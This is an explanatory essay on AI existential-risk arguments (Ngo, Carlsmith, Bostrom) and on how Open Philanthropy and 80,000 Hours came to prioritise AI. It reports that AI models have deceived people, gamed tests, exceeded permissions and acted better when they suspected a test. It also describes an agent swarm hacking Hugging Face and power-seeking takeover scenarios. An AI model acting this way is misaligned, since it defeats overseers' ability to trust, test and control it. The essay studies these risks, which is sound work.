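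Ngo's argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals; those goals will be misaligned by default; and such agents would gain control of humanity's future. He was most confident in the first premise and least confident in the second, where he thought he might have relied too much on treating AIs like people. Bostrom had mostly assumed that there would be an agent with a final goal and asked what it would do. Ngo also warned against saying that AI safety should be a priority even if the chance of catastrophe is far below 1%, since a chance that low would suggest that the underlying concepts were confused.

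Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and estimated the probability that all its premises are true. His report concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplied the probabilities.

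| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
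| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to give too low an answer, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing the argument into three premises, and got 65% × 35% × 20%, which is again about 5%. He admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also said that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

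The third and fifth premises in Carlsmith's table are the largest sources of doubt. Neither is directly about the speed of an explosion, but speed still matters to both. Carlsmith hoped that smaller failures would serve as warning shots and lead to recalls, laws and treaties, and a rapid rise in capabilities would leave less time for this to happen. So if Thorstad's objection is correct, the risk is lower but still present.

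### The steps in the light of 2025 and 2026

The feedback loop in Bostrom's first step has begun, in the sense that AI now does a growing share of AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. None of this confirms Bostrom's curve, because an AI that speeds up research can still run into harder problems and shortages of chips and power. Thorstad and Bostrom disagree about whether the AI's help outweighs these obstacles.

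AI's progress toward human level has looked more like Garfinkel's picture than the "brain in a box" scenario. Language models surpassed people at some tasks years before they did at others, and companies sold them to the public throughout. Several companies compete at the frontier, and none has a decisive strategic advantage. This is only mildly reassuring, because the equation above implies that small leads on Bostrom's curve stay small until very near the end.

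The book's discussion of goals is the part that fits language models worst. Bostrom worried about how programmers could write human values into code, and about what a machine would do with a badly specified goal. Developers now train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust its behaviour with feedback, rather than writing in a final goal. The resulting model usually understands what people mean by a request. This doesn't settle Bostrom's worry, because the AI with the electrodes could also have understood what its sponsor wanted. But developers can get a great deal of useful, mostly intended behaviour without first working out how to write human values into code. They still don't know precisely what goals, if any, their training has produced.

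The training is also far from reliable. Developers and outside testers have caught models deceiving people, gaming their tests and exceeding their permissions. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's newsletter listed a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI under the headline "The most urgent warning shot yet". Cases like these show that misalignment occurs in real systems. They are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because a model can break rules to finish a task without having a general goal of power or survival, so Ngo's doubt about long-term, large-scale goals still applies.

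The evidence on the treacherous turn is mixed. Models that misbehave openly are not waiting for the right moment, at least not competently, and their failures give engineers the early examples that Garfinkel hoped for. But according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the preconditions for the danger include a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Some recent models remark that they are probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its developers learn less from good results, and Bostrom's story, in which an AI's good behavior in a sandbox falsely reassures its developers, becomes harder to dismiss.

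Carlsmith's table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and they compete hard to build better ones. If we treat his first two premises as settled for that reason and keep his other estimates, the result is 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%. Those other estimates should probably change too, but it isn't obvious in which direction. Carlsmith put the difficulty of alignment at 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, and the risk could be higher if powerful systems arrive early and take most of those years away. It could also be lower, because the warning shots he hoped for have started while the systems are still weak enough for people to respond.

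## Why did the largest funder change its mind about AI?

Holden Karnofsky took AI seriously well before he paid anyone to work on it. In June 2010 he wrote on the blog of GiveWell, which he had co-founded three years earlier, that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate. By 2016 he was devoting more of his senior staff's time to AI than to any other cause. By then he had changed his mind about whether the people warning about AI had a sound case and whether money could help.

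### The case against rough estimates

Donors kept telling GiveWell that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones, because saving humanity is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success is enough. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky replied that a rough estimate is only one piece of evidence, and that donors should combine it with what they already know about how much good an action usually does.

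BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, did something similar. It added ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70, so the beer with more reviews would rank higher.

Suppose experience suggests that charitable actions have an average value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. Bayes's rule weights each figure by one over its variance, so experience gets a weight of 1 and the claim gets 1/*X*². The combined estimate is (*X* × 1/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²), which simplifies to *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Once claims exceed 1, a donor should expect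 less value as the claimed value rises. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the general formula for GiveWell.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the error grows as fast as the claim. Suppose instead that we measure value in orders of magnitude, and that both experience and the estimate have a spread of one order of magnitude. A claim that something is a million times better than average then shrinks to a thousand times better, which would still beat most charities. The argument is therefore a good reason to dismiss a stranger who threatens to harm trillions of people unless you hand over five dollars, but a weaker reason to dismiss a risk backed by real evidence. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula.

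### The objections of 2012

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He thought its argument was wrong and that people who accepted it would make a catastrophe more likely.

The Institute hoped to give a powerful AI a goal compatible with human values, and to have a theory showing that the goal was safe before switching the AI on. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the reasoning. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and the Institute itself said that a small mistake here could be fatal.

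Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the Institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Nearly all software worked as a tool, and Karnofsky saw no reason why a far more intelligent program could not. It would have no goals of its own and so no reason to trick anyone, and it could help people work out how to build a safe agent later.

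He also doubted that a theory written in 2012 would apply to AI when it arrived. He thought specialised programs might change the world beyond recognition first, and compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove unimportant.

The Institute itself didn't impress Karnofsky either. It had few endorsements from relevant experts and few achievements that an outsider could check, and it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. Supporters often replied that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the Institute's most prominent people rejected the argument too.

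### The Institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft and conceded much of the criticism of the Institute's past competence. He listed improvements since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan and regular checks on the bank accounts. He admitted that many of them were standard advice from a beginner's guide to running a non-profit.

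Yudkowsky argued that a safe tool would need the same kind of expert as a safe agent. If a superhuman planner recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer and nobody can check its reasoning, people have to take the advice on trust. If programmers tell the machine to prefer plans that people understand and approve of, it may find ways to win approval that have little to do with the truth. He also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Trading programs buy and sell in microseconds, and cars apply stability control without asking the driver. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

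Muehlhauser's point has held up best. The first popular language models mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but companies then turned the same models into agents because customers wanted the work done for them. Karnofsky had considered this possibility, but he thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would ignore a theory of friendliness anyway, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

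### Why were the experts silent?

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky describes an assumption that had mattered more to him than any of these arguments. He believed that an important subject would have a community of experts, and that if those experts said nothing about the Institute's ideas, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. The difference between tools and agents was his best guess at what those counterarguments were.

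After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues often had no concrete reason for dismissing the risks, and seemed either uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious.

In January 2014 Karnofsky debated existential risk with his old opponents. According to the transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he now called existential risks "a great opportunity" for donors because they had so little funding. But he accepted only for the sake of argument that the far future contains an astronomical number of lives that matter, and he saw little use in separating extinction from other global catastrophes. Yudkowsky objected that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects is 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic but doubted that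 anyone could estimate such chances well enough to use it. He also complained that Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste recommends working on existential risk regardless of whether others already do, and Yudkowsky agreed that this couldn't be right.

Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication, found it close to what the Institute had been arguing without much success, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem. Critics did not raise the tool–agent distinction, and friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that the experts he had been deferring to did not exist, because no academic field was responsible for the question.

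It was reasonable for Karnofsky to change his mind after his prediction failed. Still, if experts have no hidden refutation, their silence is no longer a reason to dismiss the risk, though it isn't evidence that the risk is large. He also relied on his own judgement that the book's published critics were unconvincing.

Developments in AI had also changed Karnofsky's mind. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect, so he became less confident that people would be able to see how a tool had reached its advice.

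### The case of 2016

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, May 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term covers both a machine that thinks like a person and a collection of narrower systems with an equally large effect.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post that made the case for spending money, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that figure and much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but worried that someone might misuse it or that a system might pursue a badly specified goal. He didn't think a globally catastrophic accident was likely. If transformative AI led to one in, say,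 one case in twenty, a 10% chance of transformative AI would mean a 0.5% chance of such an accident by 2036. That is small, but far larger than the infinitesimal chances that the Institute's donors had talked about.

On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working to reduce the risks, most of them with ties to effective altruism, and only one other funder of similar size, Elon Musk. He had worried in 2015 that Musk's gift and the success of Bostrom's book had already attracted enough money, but a survey of the field convinced him that they hadn't.

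Solvability had long been his biggest reservation, because he had assumed that the methods of the day would be obsolete by the time AI became dangerous. A real chance of transformative AI by 2036 weakened that objection, and researchers could now name problems to work on, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal. Even if the research itself proved useless, it would train people who might be needed later.

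Karnofsky's team also asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25, choosing likely critics where they could. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Karnofsky found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most of the researchers who had an opinion were broadly supportive. But most had spent little time on the question, and a few well-known researchers he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are decent evidence that researchers didn't find the project absurd, but much weaker evidence that they had examined the case for it and found it sound. Karnofsky said the conversations had raised his confidence only slightly, and he listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations.

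### What he gave up and what he kept

That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) added that he had changed his mind about effective altruists as well as AI. He had thought their preoccupation with AI strange, but now believed they had spotted an important problem early. Other causes they favoured, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, had also done well in his own investigations. He had come to see the movement as the nearest thing his organisation had to a peer group. His new view of AI improved his opinion of the movement, which in turn made him more willing to trust its arguments about AI.

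| Karnofsky's position in 2012 | His position in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Experts probably have strong unspoken counterarguments | Gave it up |
| Advanced AI will probably work as a tool | Mostly gave it up; tools might still be possible |
| Work done now will probably be irrelevant to future AI | Mostly gave it up |
| The Institute is badly run | Softened it; the Institute had improved |
| Plans without feedback usually fail | Kept a weaker version |
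| "Even a tiny chance" is a bad reason to give | Kept it |

He softened his view of untested plans partly because he had read about philanthropists and thinkers who achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning, such as Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. He also decided that he had misjudged his opponents on "even a tiny chance", because the leading people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute generally argued that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

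Karnofsky did not want to spend the whole budget on AI. He also continued to defend GiveWell's recommended charities. He rejected the claim that giving to them is irrational for someone who cares about future generations, and thought they were a sensible choice for donors with little time to investigate.

### Splitting the money between moral outlooks

In December 2016 Karnofsky called this position "worldview diversification". He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, and the policy was to put substantial money behind each worldview he found plausible.

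Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dollar spent on AI safety does 1,000 units of good if future people count, and a dollar spent on malaria nets does 10. If only people alive today count, AI safety does 1 unit and nets do 10. A funder who gives the first outlook a probability of just 2% gets an expected value of about 21 for AI safety (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 1) and 10 for nets. Maximising expected value would send every dollar to AI safety until its returns fell, because of an outlook the funder thinks is almost certainly wrong. Worldview diversification prevents this by giving each plausible outlook its own budget, however large the numbers are in the others.

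Like the 2011 argument, the policy is meant to stop whoever claims the highest stakes from taking everything. In 2014 Karnofsky had already told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that his job was to be broad and that he would not put all his eggs in one basket.

AI funding could therefore grow by competing mainly with other work that serves the same worldview, such as preventing engineered pandemics, while global health and animal welfare kept their own shares. Funding for every area can also rise when total giving rises. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving grew by more than half in 2025, but acknowledges that some budget decisions between worldviews are still zero-sum.

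A strict longtermist can object that if future people do count, much of the money spent on other outlooks achieves little by comparison. The policy also has no formula for dividing money between outlooks, so the funder has to make the most important decision by judgement.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy made its most controversial AI grant in March 2017, committing $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety.

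The grant was hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's argument a year earlier that AI safety was neglected, because OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman criticised the decision in a post titled "An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive", and argued elsewhere that OpenAI made humanity less safe by adding another competitor to the AI race. Critics also pointed to a conflict of interest that Open Philanthropy had disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

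Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. A board seat turned out to be a poor way to gain lasting influence over OpenAI, if that was the aim. It is harder to judge whether Karnofsky's years there improved the company's safety work, because nobody knows what it would have done without him. But the critics' main worry was reasonable, and it resembled Karnofsky's own complaint in 2012 that people trying to make AI safe might make it more dangerous.

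### Cotra's forecast

Karnofsky had based his 10% estimate partly on conversations and evidence he could not publish. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast that others could inspect. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, projected how quickly computation would get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, and used these figures to estimate when someone could afford the training.

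Cotra used biology to estimate the computation. Her lowest estimate was the amount a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was the amount all animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. The estimates in between were for training an artificial network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain. She weighted these possibilities by how plausible she found them and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

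The two ends are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the median depends heavily on the weights. Yudkowsky thought the whole method was misguided, because evolution and engineers use computation so differently that we can learn little about one from the other. It is also somewhat ironic that Karnofsky's organisation produced a long calculation from uncertain inputs, though the report gave a wide range of dates and Cotra treated it as a draft.

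In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to about 2040, partly because she was now forecasting a less demanding milestone, AI that could take over AI research. Her original forecast had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed to a sixteenth, while halving every eight months cuts it to about one 33,000th.

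AI has not yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is too early for a final judgment on Cotra's date or Karnofsky's 20-year window. But the error so far has been to expect AI to progress too slowly, the opposite of Yudkowsky's mistake in 1999.

### Berger's change of view

Alexander Berger, now the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, joined the organisation to research global health and spent most of his time there on health and policy. He writes in the letter from Coefficient Giving that he was glad his colleagues worked on AI but doubted that it was as important or as solvable as they thought. For several years he half expected progress to slow, and each year it didn't. By March 2026 he regarded continued rapid progress as the default, and he was struck that people who expected AGI soon had predicted events so much better than he had. His evidence included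 a chart from the evaluation group METR, which shows the length of software task that a leading model can complete half the time rising from seconds in 2020 to hours in 2026.

Karnofsky changed his mind because he failed to find a good counterargument, while Berger changed his because he watched the technology improve. Berger's evidence is firmer, but it is mainly about how fast AI is advancing. He also noted that expecting recent trends to continue is how financial bubbles form.

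Berger has also become more confident about the grants. In an interview for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said the early bets on AI now "look quite prescient". He is judging his own organisation's record, but the article gives a concrete example. After a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started, and Berger said this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy.

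## How did AI rise to the top of 80,000 Hours' career rankings?

In 2016, 80,000 Hours moved AI to the top of the list of problems it recommends to people choosing a career. At the time, Karnofsky's senior staff were spending more time on AI than on any other cause. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill had founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. It publishes articles, a podcast and a job board, and gives free one-to-one advice. Its rankings matter partly because a career is harder to redirect than a donation, especially after years of specialized training such as a doctorate in machine learning.

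80,000 Hours' early advice was mostly about global health. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026), Todd traces this focus to data that the philosopher Toby Ord showed him on how much good different health treatments do per dollar. Todd now estimates that money does about 20 times as much good for the world's poorest people as for poor people in rich countries, and that choosing the best treatments makes it do five times as much again, so a donation can do about 100 times as much good as one to a typical domestic cause. If so, a banker who donates half their salary may do more good than most charity workers. 80,000 Hours became known for recommending this approach, called "earning to give", in which people take well-paid jobs in order to donate. It now suggests this mainly to people who don't feel motivated to work on its top problems directly.

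Earning to give was a poor fit for AI safety. *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017), the profile that made the case for AI to 80,000 Hours' readers, reported that by 2017 the field had more money than it could use and too few researchers.

### One example among many in 2014

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) scored eleven causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Research into which causes matter most tied for first with promoting effective altruism, each scoring 5, 4 and 5. Global catastrophic risks came third with 4, 2 and 5. The 2 for tractability reflected great uncertainty about what would reduce such risks. AI appeared only within this category, as one of three emerging technologies that might be dangerous, and 80,000 Hours described the concern as "an unusual view we take seriously".

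Concern for the distant future was already affecting the scores. About 60 billion animals were being raised for food each year, but 80,000 Hours gave factory farming only 2 for importance because ending it did not seem to be among the best ways to make the long-term future go well. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that it might be biased, because it and its parent charity worked on the two top-ranked causes.

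The scores were rough, and a 4 did not stand for any particular amount of good, so 80,000 Hours needed units to say how much better one cause was than another.

### How the scores work

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a way to estimate how much good one more person or dollar would do, by putting numbers on a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability. Solvability here means the fraction of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Open Philanthropy created the first version of the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute.

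Multiplying the value of a full solution by that fraction, then dividing by current effort, gives the good done per unit of extra effort. Each score is logarithmic, so two extra points mean ten times as much, and adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. 80,000 Hours began defining solvability as this percentage in February 2017, replacing a qualitative rating.

Wiblin put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1% to 10%. On the scale rubric, removing a 1% risk of extinction earns 14 points and removing a 10% risk earns 16, so AI got 15. The table compares AI with health in poor countries, using health scores implied by the inputs in 80,000 Hours' *Global health*.

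| Factor | AI, 2017 | Points | Health in poor countries | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1–10% risk of serious catastrophe | 15 | 200–500 million healthy years lost annually | about 13 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million a year | 8 | $300 billion a year | 0 |
| Solvability | Doubling effort cuts the risk by about 1% | 4 | "Highly tractable" | 8 at most |
| Total | | 27 | | 21 at most |

A difference of six points represents a factor of a thousand. This is consistent with EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, which reports that 80,000 Hours rated AI over a thousand times as promising as developing-world health, the lowest-ranked of the ten areas listed, in its 2016 ranking.

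A score of 27 also implies an estimate of how much one person's career could reduce the risk. If the risk is 3%, the logarithmic midpoint of Wiblin's range, doubling a field of about 100 people would remove 1% of it, or 0.03 percentage points. Each newcomer's share would be 0.0003 percentage points, or about one in 300,000. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely on such absolute figures and to use the scores only for comparison.

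### Where AI's lead came from

AI ranked above health mainly because it was more neglected. It scored eight points higher than health on neglectedness and two points higher on scale, but four points lower on solvability. Part of that lead comes from how 80,000 Hours defined the two problems. The $10 million for AI safety covered only people deliberately working on it, while the $300 billion for health covered health spending of every kind. According to the framework, narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. If doubling the $300 billion solved the whole health problem, each healthy year would cost roughly $860, whereas the cheapest treatments cost under $100 per healthy year. Comparing AI safety with those treatments alone would therefore narrow the gap by about two points.

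Future generations affect the ranking through the scale score. Without them, a 3% chance of a disaster that kills eight billion people means 240 million expected deaths, or 2.4 million for each year of the century. At 40 healthy years lost per death, that is nearly 100 million healthy years annually, which gives AI a scale score of 12 instead of 15. AI would still lead health by 24 points to 21, a factor of about thirty, but that lead would then depend heavily on the guess that doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk. The lead would disappear if the figure were 0.03%, and nobody in 2017 could have measured whether 1% or 0.03% was closer to the truth.

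80,000 Hours counted future generations, though less heavily than some longtermist arguments do. It gave the same score to removing a 1% risk of extinction as to saving a billion healthy years of life every year. If those savings last a century, they amount to about 1.4 billion lifetimes, which implies that humanity's future is worth about 140 billion lives. Using Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 100 trillion lives would have added nearly six points to AI's score.

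The long-term future matters much more to the ranking when AI is compared with factory farming. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OmariZi asked why AI ranked so far above factory farming when their summaries looked alike. Todd answered that the two scored about the same on neglectedness and solvability, but that AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects. Someone who cares about animals and doubts that anyone can predictably influence the far future has good reason to rank factory farming above AI.

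People close to 80,000 Hours disagreed with the ranking too. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute plotted the scores on his blog and gave his own answers in *Best problems to work on?*. He named better collective reasoning, ageing and existential risk as the great problems. Among existential risks, he ranked AI third, behind nuclear war and biotechnology. He added that AI might still come first for a research group like his, which could help address its neglect.

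### From scores to judgement

Wiblin's profile illustrated the danger with a drug-designing system whose goal is to reduce cancer. The system produces a compound that protects people for years and then kills them all, because dead people can't get cancer. He told readers who found such scenarios unlikely that people buy fire insurance without being certain they will have a fire. The insurance argument is a good reason to do something about AI, but it does not show that AI should rank first.

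A later version of the profile raised the estimated risk to about 10% and put funding at around $100 million a year. On the 2017 rubric, the higher risk would add one point and the tenfold growth in spending would subtract two. AI would then score 16, 6 and 4, and its total would fall by only one point, to 26.

In August 2022, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) replaced it and became the longest profile 80,000 Hours had published. Hilton expected substantial progress in AI within a few decades, perhaps to the point where machines outperformed people at most or all tasks. He argued that disaster could come by accident, if researchers failed to solve technical safety problems, or through deliberate human action, for example if AI worsened conflict between states. He thought some of these risks were existential and that too few people were working on them.

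80,000 Hours used to get its ranking by adding up scores, but now relies on editorial judgement. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained in the forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that staff gather views from inside and outside the organisation, and that she makes the final editorial decision without a formula to combine them. This avoids false precision, but readers can no longer change one number and recalculate the ranking.

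### The turn to AGI in 2025

AI had ranked first for nine years before 80,000 Hours reorganised itself around it. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, few people were working on the risks, and laws and norms that would be hard to change later had not yet taken shape.

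80,000 Hours kept its existing articles on other problems online, though less prominently, and went ahead with a book version of its general career guide. It continued to list other kinds of work on its job board but set a higher bar for them. It would mostly stop publishing new articles unrelated to AGI and researching careers outside AI, but would still cover biosecurity where AI affects it. 80,000 Hours said its values had not changed and that it would still follow the evidence about where people can do the most good.

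When 80,000 Hours posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, many commenters were dismayed, including some who agreed about AI. One commenter, who worked full-time on AI and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, thought central organisations should not commit to one cause. They argued that putting existential risk first requires longtermism and perhaps fanaticism about small probabilities, and that AGI would not obviously be more dangerous if it arrived sooner.

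University groups had a practical worry about trust. An organiser in Chicago said that the group ended its introductory course by encouraging students to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, and would now probably stop. Another commenter said that sending newcomers there felt like "a bit of a bait and switch" if all the advice led to AI. Others answered that stating a preference openly is more honest than pretending to be neutral. They were right about newcomers, who can now see what they are getting. But 80,000 Hours had earned much of its reputation by advising on many causes, and it kept its name and audience when it narrowed its focus.

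Several people therefore wanted a separate AI organisation, and wanted the original to continue even in a reduced form. Staff replied that they had considered a second website and might still build one, but had to decide how to use their existing staff and website. They said the existing site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. They recommended other advisers, such as Probably Good, to people who wanted broader guidance.

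One commenter asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities. Chana Messinger, a new staff member, conceded that 80,000 Hours could be wrong about AI risk, and that its decision could put off part of its audience or damage the community that had produced many of the people now working on AI. She still wanted organisations to act on their beliefs.

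The original announcement called AGI by 2030 plausible, but 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" after January 2026. It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. A delay of a few years does not undermine the strategy, since people who change careers now would still have time to contribute.

It is less clear how 80,000 Hours would decide to return to a broader focus. It set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course and promised to identify warning signs, but did not name any in the announcement. It also acknowledges in the notes to its current list that its views on other problems will go out of date because it has stopped investigating them. This makes it less likely to notice if another problem becomes more pressing than AI.

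### The list in 2026

80,000 Hours' rankings changed more below AI than at the top between 2016 and 2026. *What are the most pressing world problems?* (2018) listed pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change alongside AI. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved factory farming into the top group, roughly level with nuclear weapons, and moved climate change out. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, placed nuclear weapons under great power conflict, and removed two entries, promoting effective altruism and researching priorities. 80,000 Hours still valued both but found it confusing to rank them against the problems they were meant to help solve. By June 2026, AI problems held the first two places.

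| List | Where AI stood | What stood beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An example within global catastrophic risks, third of 11 | Priorities research and effective altruism above; factory farming and global health below |
| 2016 | First of ten | Effective altruism and priorities research, the only other areas in the top tier |
| 2018–2022 | First | Pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change |
| October 2024 | First | Factory farming joined the top group; climate change left it |
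| June 2026 | First (power-seeking AI) and second (extreme power concentration) | Engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health, climate change |

80,000 Hours (2026) says that problems created by advanced AI are the most pressing "by a considerable margin", and that it would change its strategy if it stopped believing this. It thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly still come first even if it set aside concern for future generations and animals, provided AGI is transformative and could arrive as soon as 2030. If it dropped all its main assumptions, including the one about AGI, factory farming and global health would rise in its rankings.

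Todd's article, adapted from his 2026 book *80,000 Hours*, presents the history as a search for larger and more neglected problems, moving from global health to factory farming, pandemics and then AI. He says AI became the leading candidate in 2016, after a neural network mastered Go much sooner than expected. The old lists show a less direct route, because in 2014 global catastrophic risks already ranked above factory farming and global health, and the top causes were ways of finding and supporting other causes.

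The argument from neglectedness has also weakened. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working on AI safety in 2017. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the version of the book chapter on 80,000 Hours' site, puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000, with only tens of people on many other AI risks. A tenfold rise lowers the score by two points on the old rubric, so AI could lose its lead over health only if the field grew far more or people lowered their estimates of the risk.

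### Did the rankings change careers?

By late 2016, 80,000 Hours had recorded just over 1,500 "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" at a direct cost of about £700,000, or roughly £470 each (80,000 Hours, 2016). The adjustment gives more weight to career changes that 80,000 Hours expects to do more good, so the total depends partly on its own view of which careers are valuable.

In a sample of people who had changed their plans, 80,000 Hours found that 15% said they had switched problems and now intended to work only on its top areas, which would mean over 200 people in 2016. AI safety was one of four such areas, along with biosecurity, priorities research and promoting effective altruism, so fewer than 200 may have chosen AI. They were also describing intentions, and some will not have found jobs.

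According to 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, the organisation has helped more than 1,000 people shift their careers towards the problem. That is a large number for a field it estimated at a few thousand people in 2026. But "helped" can cover anything from reading an article to getting a job through its advisers, and many of these people were probably already interested in AI. Public interest in AI also grew greatly after 2022, so some of them would have moved without any advice.

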